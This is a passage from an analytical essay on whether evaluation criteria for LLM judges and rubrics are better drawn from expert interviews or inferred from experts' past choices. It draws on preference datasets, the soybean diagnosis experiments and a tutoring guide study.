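
People interpret criteria differently too. Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, used MultiPref, a dataset in which four people compare each pair of answers on helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness and then give an overall preference. Their rule picked a winner only if one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none. The rule contradicted a rater's overall choice in 16 of 2,707 cases (0.6%) when applied to that rater's own scores, and in 780 of the same cases (28.8%) when applied to the average scores of the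 other three raters.

A person's own scores on the three criteria therefore predict their verdict almost perfectly, but someone else's scores predict it much less well. The halo effect may explain part of this difference.

Some of the missing information is unwritten conventions that raters share. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that automated judges came closest to human raters where a rubric level described something visible in the text. They matched less well, and all erred in the same direction, where a level's meaning seemed to depend on context, such as how an essay compared with other learners' essays. The study didn't establish whether the judges lacked the conventions, shared habits from training or tended to avoid top marks. If the clinician expects less of a first-year trainee, a model without this information will probably apply "adequate" too strictly.

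### When the list leaves the winner open

Even if everyone agrees on the score for each criterion, the list may not determine a winner. Suppose the clinician's rubric covers reasoning, honesty about awkward findings, clarity and safety. Page A is better on the first three, and page B is safer. If the weights add up to 1, A's advantage is

*w*₁ + *w*₂ + *w*₃ − *w*₄ = 1 − 2*w*₄

where *w*₄ is the weight of safety. If she says that every weight lies between 0.2 and 0.4, the advantage is at least 0.2, so A wins whatever the exact weights are. If safety could count for as much as 0.55, the advantage could be −0.1, and the rubric no longer settles the matter.

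Pan and colleagues tried limits like these on HUMAINE, a dataset in which people compare chatbots on four criteria and then choose an overall winner. In 78.0% of 30,425 comparisons, one chatbot was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, so no weights were needed to pick a winner. Picking that chatbot contradicted only 0.9% of people's definite overall choices in these comparisons. Limiting each weight to between 0.2 and 0.4 settled another 2.5% of comparisons, but these verdicts contradicted 3.9% of the definite choices. The same people compared the chatbots on the criteria and picked the winner, so the halo effect may have made conflicts look rarer than they are.

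A language model often fills such a gap without mentioning it. In another experiment, the researchers gave six fairly small models the exact result of each comparison on five criteria. They told the models to withhold a verdict if each response was better on at least one criterion, and explicitly forbade deciding by majority. The models correctly handled every case without a conflict, but they picked a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Many of these picks changed when the researchers swapped the order of the responses. In all 577 cases where a model picked the same response both times, that response was better on more criteria.

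Models that reasoned before answering broke the rule only twice in 9,720 judgements. But good reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. When GPT-6.1-sol judged actual responses without any rule for conflicts, it picked a winner in 44% of conflict cases, and in about two-thirds of those it didn't state what trade-off it had assumed. When it had an explicit rule to withhold a verdict, it never picked a winner in these cases. The prompt that Clifford and colleagues gave their judges allowed only "A" or "B" as an answer, so whenever the constitution didn't determine a winner, the judge had to choose on some other basis without stating it.

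A list can also fail to settle a verdict because both responses satisfy it equally. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers scored AI-written legal work generated at three intended levels of quality. When work from different levels was compared on a single criterion, the scores tied about three-quarters of the time.

### How much of the accuracy belongs to the judge?

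If a judge's verdicts depend partly on its own preferences, then part of the constitution's accuracy isn't evidence about the people whose choices it is meant to explain. One sign of this would be overall verdicts that don't follow from the judge's own scores on the criteria. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites measurements in which criterion scores explained from 10% of the variation in a judge's overall verdicts, for DeepSeek-R1-32B, to 74%, for GPT-4o-mini. A low figure doesn't prove that the judge used hidden criteria, because random variation in the verdicts would lower it too.

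The simplest test is to run the same judge without the list. Clifford and colleagues don't report this test, so we can't tell how much the refined principles contributed to the 65.5%. Findeis and colleagues did run it on AlpacaEval, and the list added nothing measurable.

But "added nothing" can also mean that the list and the judge contain the same information. In an invented example, a judge predicts 74 of the clinician's 100 choices without a list and 76 with it, while someone with no medical opinions predicts 70 by applying the list mechanically. The list adds 2 correct predictions to the judge's total, and the judge adds 6 to the list's. The other 18 of the 26 correct predictions above chance could have come from either, so these data can't be used to divide them between the two. This test requires criteria that someone with no medical opinions can check.

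To separate the list's influence from the judge's own views more clearly, a researcher has to make the two disagree. Reversing the recorded choices before extracting principles does this for a whole dataset. The researcher can also reverse one principle at a time. If the list is changed to favor pages without a finding against a heart attack and the judge still prefers pages with one, it is probably following its own view on that point. The researcher should also try a placebo, a list of the same length extracted by the same method after shuffling the clinician's choices. The placebo would contain whatever the model tends to propose anyway but no information about her, so only an improvement over it would be evidence that the real list describes her preferences.

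### Different lists with the same accuracy

Even if the list passes these tests and clearly improves the judge's predictions, it may not contain the clinician's reasons, because a quite different list might improve the predictions just as much. For example, judges given the two very different PRISM constitutions described earlier correctly predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices.

Clifford and colleagues also got nearly equal accuracy from varied and repetitive lists, which they made by selecting from the same candidates in two ways. With refined principles, a majority vote scored 65.8% on average with the varied lists and 65.9% with the repetitive ones. Someone who read only a repetitive list might conclude that people care most about concrete examples, and someone who read only a varied list that they care about a much wider range of things. The accuracies give no reason to prefer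 either conclusion.

Lists of criteria can tie in this way whenever the qualities they describe occur together. In the legal dataset, the response that Yang and colleagues had designed to be better was also longer in 99.3% of comparisons. "Select the longer response" and "select the response with the deeper analysis" would therefore have almost the same accuracy. Almost none of the comparisons could show what the lawyers do when the better response is shorter.

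### Changing one quality and asking again

The researchers therefore kept each output designed to be excellent and had the model rewrite the weaker one to be longer than the excellent one. Twelve of the lawyers then judged 300 of these new pairs, having already seen the original versions. They had preferred the excellent output in 70.3% of the original pairs, but preferred it in only 43.7% of the new ones.

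The researchers estimate the influence of length with a simple model:

before = 50 + *Q* + *L* = 70.3

after = 50 + *Q* − *L* = 43.7

*L* is the advantage an output gets from being longer, and *Q* is the advantage the excellent output gets from everything else. Solving the equations gives *L* = 13.3 points and *Q* = 7.0 points, so length accounts for about two-thirds of the original advantage. The estimate of *Q* is uncertain, with a 95% interval from 0.7 to 13.2 points.

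This doesn't show that the lawyers simply liked length, because a model asked for a much longer answer may also include more useful analysis, and the researchers say they can't separate the two. In the original comparisons, a larger difference in length didn't make the lawyers noticeably more likely to prefer the longer output, which would be odd if they were rewarding length itself. Still, the second set of choices makes the first much weaker evidence that lawyers recognise deep analysis.

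Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tried to make cleaner edits. They tested length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and flattery of the user. For each feature, a language model rewrote a response to add it, then rewrote the result to remove it. Rewriting can change other things, such as the general polish of the text, so the researchers compared the two rewritten versions and left out the original. Three people judged each of 100 pairs per feature.

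People chose the flattering version about half the time, while language model judges chose it about 75% to 85% of the time. If we gave those models a constitution that didn't mention flattery, their bias toward it could still affect the verdicts.

The results from the edited pairs also differed from existing preference data. In a sample of the data used to train several reward models, when only one of two responses had jargon, people chose it 54.4% of the time. When only one had a list, they chose it 65.5% of the time. A method that infers criteria from these choices could reasonably identify both as things people like. In the edited pairs, however, having more of a feature correlated slightly negatively with people's choices, with an average of −0.12 across the five features. The prompts and the people also differed between the two datasets, so the edits may not explain the whole change.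 But the change is what we would expect if jargon and lists often accompany good answers without being what people like about them.

Both studies tested qualities the researchers had picked themselves, not a list produced by an interview or Inverse Constitutional AI. Testing the clinician's list would take fairly little work, because the researcher needs only the pages on which two equally accurate lists disagree. If one list rewards ruling out alternatives and the other rewards cautious wording, a model can write a blunt page that rules out a heart attack and a cautious one that doesn't. Someone with medical training can then check that the pages match in other respects. The clinician's choices between such pages would show which list is closer to what sways her, but not whether she is aware of it.

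## Is it better to ask experts or to infer from their choices?

Criteria inferred from an expert's past choices usually predict her verdicts better than the criteria she states, provided she has made many choices and the new cases resemble the old ones. Asking her seems better for faults too rare to show up in her choices and for unfamiliar kinds of cases, though researchers have tested this much less.

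Few studies have tried both methods on the same task, and comparing scores across projects doesn't help much. In the CoVal project, criteria that people wrote themselves predicted individual choices a little over 60% of the time, but the inference studies used different questions. The news-reporting judge built from expert interviews did better than two coding agents, but the agents had no expert labels to learn from.

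### Can people state their own policy?

Researchers can use policy capturing to check how well people describe their own judgment. They ask judges how much weight they give each cue, then compare the answers with weights fitted to the judges' verdicts. Slovic and Lichtenstein's 1971 review of such studies found that judges overstated the importance of minor cues and understated how much they relied on a few major ones. For example, a clinician might divide 100 points evenly among eight qualities when two of them would predict most of her choices. Some of the mismatch may come from the fitted weights, which are unreliable when cues are correlated.

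In later experiments, Reilly and Doherty showed people their own fitted policy mixed in with other people's. Many could pick out their own, even when the weights they had stated described it poorly. A researcher could likewise show the clinician the list inferred from her choices among nine lists inferred from her colleagues' choices. She would have a 10% chance of guessing correctly. Picking the right list wouldn't mean that she endorsed every item, though, because she might recognize it from one unusual criterion.

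Ben-David and Mandel (1995), in *Classification Accuracy*, asked business students for whole rules instead of weights. The students graded 100 imaginary lecturers, each described by four ratings, such as attitude towards students. They then wrote if-then rules meant to reproduce their own grades. The researchers also fitted models to 70% of each student's grades and tested the rules and models on the rest. The table gives the mean squared error, the average squared gap between predicted and actual grades on a five-point scale.

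| Source of the predictions | Average error |
|---|---|
| Neural network fitted to the student's grades | 0.34 |
| Regression fitted to the student's grades | 0.57 |
| The student's own rules | 1.36 |

(The published averages are slightly lower, apparently because the researchers divided the fourteen students' totals by fifteen.)

The grades had a standard deviation of 0.99, so giving every lecturer the average grade would have produced an error of about 0.98. The students' rules had a larger error on average. Regression predicted the grades better than the rules did for 13 of the 14 students.

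But the task was hard. Four ratings with five levels each allow 625 combinations, and the students wrote about 13 rules each to cover them. The students were not experts and had no chance to test and revise their rules. Only 14 of the 39 who graded the lecturers completed the rules to their own satisfaction. The study shows that people can apply a policy fairly consistently and still write it down badly at the first attempt.

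### An expert's rules for soybean diseases

In the best-known comparison of the two routes, Michalski and Chilausky (1980) diagnosed soybean diseases using rules taken from a plant pathologist and rules that a program learned from several hundred diagnosed plants. *A Computer-Based Advisory System for Diagnosing Soybean Diseases in Illinois*, by Michalski, Davis and colleagues, gives results for 340 test cases. Both sets of rules could produce several diagnoses for a plant, with the best match first.

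| Result | Expert's rules | Learned rules |
|---|---|---|
| First diagnosis correct | 71.8% | 97.6% |
| Correct diagnosis among those offered | 96.9% | 100% |
| Average number of diagnoses offered | 2.90 | 2.64 |

The expert's rules nearly always included the right disease but often ranked another one above it.

Michie (1985), in *Current Developments in Artificial Intelligence and Expert Systems*, gives different figures, based on 376 test cases. The expert, Barry Jacobsen, wrote rules that were 83% accurate at first, and he worked on them until they reached 93%. The learned rules misdiagnosed only one plant. Jacobsen then adopted the program's rules for his own reference, which suggests that he found them sensible as well as accurate. Michie had a stake in the result because his laboratory had developed a similar program that was on sale.

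The program relied on expert knowledge as well as cases. Someone who knew the field had to choose which plant features to record, and Ben-David and Mandel point out that the program also started with knowledge derived from experts. They describe the experiment as a comparison between expert rules and a method that already used expert knowledge.

The expert's rules also lost something in translation. Michalski and colleagues scored each disease by giving 80% of the weight to its important signs and 20% to its confirmatory ones, percentages that they had assumed. They explain that if any important sign of downy mildew is missing, such as mildew on the underside of the leaves, the plant probably has something else. But in their worked example, the mildew is on the upper side. The plant meets six of the seven important conditions and half of the confirmatory ones, so downy mildew scores

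0.8 × 6/7 + 0.2 × 1/2 = 0.79

This is above the cut-off of 0.65, so the system still offers downy mildew as an alternative. A sign that should nearly have ruled the disease out lowered its score by only about 0.11 points. The researchers tried other ways of combining the conditions and found that averaging worked best, so averaging may not explain much of the gap.

At least one of the expert's rules may also have contained a simple mistake. In *Soybean data explanation*, Bloedorn (1992) reports that Marion Edwards of the University of Buckingham checked the rule for one root disease. It required below-normal rainfall, but all ten plants with that disease in her copy of the data had above-normal rainfall. A reversed inequality sign would explain this. Edwards also couldn't reproduce the published results for the expert's rules, though her data may not have matched the original.

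The experiment is therefore good evidence that a few hundred labelled cases contain useful information that an expert's first account leaves out, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Michalski, Mozetic and colleagues (1986), in *The Multi-Purpose Incremental Learning System AQ15*, later reported that learned rules were about as accurate as human experts in three areas of medicine. This result compares the rules with the experts' diagnoses, not with rules the experts could have written.

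### Do language models explain experts better than experts do?

Cho and colleagues compared two guides to how expert mathematics tutors respond to children's mistakes. An earlier team had written one by interviewing four expert tutors and condensing their answers into three steps: infer the type of error, determine a strategy, and identify the intention behind it, each with a menu of options. GPT-4o wrote the other, a description of how the experts think, from 320 short tutoring conversations that each included a novice's response and an expert's. A typical version had eight steps, including "Acknowledge the Student's Effort".

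GPT-4o then used each guide to respond to 122 new mistakes. It also scored the responses from 0 to 10 on how useful, caring and human-sounding they were. The table shows how far each average score exceeded GPT-4o's average without a guide. The figure for the experts is one published difference subtracted from another.

| Who wrote the responses | Guide | Points above GPT-4o with no guide |
|---|---|---|
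| GPT-4o | Inferred from tutors' responses | 0.72 |
| GPT-4o | Drawn from interviews with tutors | 0.47 |
| GPT-4o | Written by GPT-4o without any examples | 0.43 |
| Expert tutors | None | 0.04 |

The expert tutors scored hardly better than a model with no guide. A guide that led GPT-4o to respond exactly as the experts did would have scored lower than all three guides in the table, so the scores can't show which guide best explains what experts do. The researchers already have the data for a better test, since each conversation comes with a novice's response and an expert's. They could hide the labels and see which guide helps a model pick the expert's response most often.

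The second experiment tested the guides on 456 people who had never tutored mathematics. The inferred guide brought their scores 0.52 points closer to the experts' than the interview guide did. It had a clear advantage of 0.82 points on caring, but no significant advantage on usefulness. Its instructions were to begin by acknowledging the student's effort, and about 60% of the responses from people who used it opened with something like "Good try". The interview guide listed encouraging the student as one of many options.

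Layout may therefore explain much of the result. When the researchers limited GPT-4o to three steps, the same number as in the interview guide, the inferred guide was no longer significantly better in either experiment. An interviewer could also have turned the tutors' answers into instructions for beginners.

Eight experienced tutors rated 40 of the responses between them. The rank correlation between their ratings and GPT-4o's was .79 for caring but only .54 for usefulness. No children saw the responses, so we don't know whether either guide helps them learn.

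Some evidence suggests that the inferred guide contains real knowledge of mathematics teaching. It scored 0.4 to 0.6 points higher on usefulness than general tips for tutors of any subject, though the two scored about the same overall. The inferred guide also kept its overall advantage over the interview guide when the researchers repeated the first experiment with Claude Haiku 4.5 and Sonnet 4.5, but the interview guide did better with the much weaker Claude 3 Haiku. So a capable model can turn experts' responses into guidance that works at least as well as one set of interview findings, which is a narrower claim than the one in the paper's title.

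### Criteria from experts, users and models

Developers often ask a language model for criteria without consulting experts or showing it anyone's choices. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2024) compared this with asking people. Five dietitians, five mathematics teachers, ten people who had used such services, and five language models each wrote criteria for answers to a request, then revised the list after reading three chatbot answers.

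The experts wrote the most specific criteria. For a question about breakfast cereal, one dietitian required less than 20% of the daily value for added sugar and at least 10% for fibre and protein. A model's criterion was a detailed assessment of the added sugar, which leaves the marker to decide how much is acceptable. The users cared more about layout and plain language.

After reading the answers, people added criteria about mistakes and omissions, while the models mostly described what the answers already contained. One answer recommended diets that a dietitian considered unsuitable, so she added a criterion against them, but the models didn't. Sometimes a model's criterion contradicted an expert's. One teacher wanted a hint to stop after the first step, but a model's criterion required the answer to break down the next steps as well. A rubric containing that criterion would penalise the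 response that the teacher preferred.

Reading the answers also narrowed the experts' attention. The dietitians wrote an average of 2.6 criteria about asking the user follow-up questions before seeing the answers, but only 0.6 afterwards. Criteria about being easy to understand rose from zero to 4.2. This complicates the earlier advice to begin interviews with real cases. It may be best to first give the clinician only the patient's notes and ask what a good argument should contain, then show her the trainees' pages.

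The study didn't test whether any of the lists led to better marking. The models were also much weaker than current ones and received only a simple prompt, so a better prompt might have produced more specific criteria.

### Time, rare faults and new kinds of case

Giving verdicts can be much quicker than explaining them. Most of Ben-David and Mandel's students graded the 100 lecturers in under 20 minutes but needed more than an hour to write their rules. But a diagnostic argument takes longer to judge than four ratings. If the clinician needs three minutes per page, comparing 200 pairs will take her 20 hours, while two long interviews might take four hours. Inference saves her time mainly when someone has already recorded her verdicts.

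Inferring criteria from experts' choices may not require hundreds of examples if a language model writes the criteria. In Cho and colleagues' experiment, guides based on one to three conversations gave unstable results, but adding conversations beyond a certain number brought no consistent improvement.

Rare faults are harder to infer from choices, however serious they are. Suppose one page in 100 proposes a drug the patient is allergic to. About 2% of pairs will include such a page, so 200 comparisons will contain only about four examples. The original Inverse Constitutional AI method would drop a principle about allergies because it applies to less than 10% of the pairs. ICAI+ has a lower threshold, but it will also drop the principle if its first 50 test comparisons contain no example, and there is a 37% chance of that.

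If an interviewer asks the clinician what would make her fail a page immediately, she may well mention allergies within a minute. Experts sometimes forget things, so the interviewer should also ask about specific dangers. Someone collecting choices could deliberately add pages with dangerous faults, but would first have to learn from an expert like her which faults to add.

Inferred rules can rely on shortcuts that fail on new kinds of case. The soybean program learned two alternative sets of conditions for purple seed stain. The second requires normal leaves and abnormal seeds of normal size, but doesn't require the seeds to be purple. This may have been enough to distinguish the disease from the others in the data. But if a new disease turned the seeds green and left their size and the leaves normal, the rule would still diagnose purple seed stain. A plant pathologist asked for the criteria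 would presumably have included the colour.

A list inferred from the clinician's verdicts on chest pain could contain similar shortcuts. The rule "Select the page that discusses the heart tracing" might predict her choices well for chest pain but fail for arguments about broken wrists. She could probably say in advance that a heart tracing matters only when the heart might be the problem. But neither the soybean experiment nor the tutoring study tested its rules on a new kind of case, so it isn't clear how much better an expert's own criteria would work there.

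### Combining the two routes

The simplest combination is to ask the expert what to look at and infer from her choices how much each thing matters. This fits Dawes's finding that the cues judges choose are more useful than the weights they assign. Michie likewise thought that experts can easily name the relevant measurements, although they often add unnecessary ones. In his laboratory's method, the expert supplies example cases, a program infers rules from them, and the expert checks whether she understands the rules and agrees with them. If she doesn't, she can edit them or supply more examples.

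It should also help to show the expert the cases that the rules get wrong and ask her what made the difference. Her answers could supply exceptions to the rules, like the ones a model writes in ICAI+.

A method called ripple-down rules works much like this. When the system reaches a wrong conclusion, the expert names a feature that distinguishes the new case from the case that prompted the faulty rule. The system then attaches an exception to that rule and leaves the others unchanged. In *Induction of Ripple-Down Rules Applied to Modeling Large Databases*, Gaines and Compton also describe a program that builds such rules from recorded cases. An expert could start with the program's rules and correct them.

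Before asking the clinician to explain a choice the list failed to predict, the researcher should have her judge the pair again without reminding her of her earlier choice, because some of these choices will be her own slips. In the earlier example, the list predicted 78 of 100 choices, and she chose the page she generally preferred 90% of the time. If her slips are unrelated to the list's errors, the list was right about her preference in eight or nine of the 22 choices it failed to predict. If the researcher asks her to justify those slips, she may invent criteria to fit them.

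Only partial tests of such combinations exist. Jacobsen's improvement from 83% to 93% shows that an expert can do much better after seeing how his rules perform, though the second figure is too high if he revised them on the same plants used to test them. EvalGen, whose criteria a person had confirmed, caught more bad product descriptions than SPADE with fewer checks. In the university chatbot project that Szymanski and colleagues followed, experts saw the automated judge's mistakes but couldn't test their corrections.

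In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski and colleagues recommend that experts write criteria before seeing any answers and, if the budget allows, review the answers later. They base this on the differences between the lists of criteria and haven't tested the whole workflow.

A fair test would give each method the same amount of expert time. If several clinicians each gave ten hours, one group could spend them in interviews, another could compare pages, and a third could compare pages for seven hours and spend three correcting the list of criteria inferred from their choices. The researcher would then use each list to predict its clinician's verdicts on new pages, including some with rare, dangerous faults and some about kinds of illness missing from the first set.
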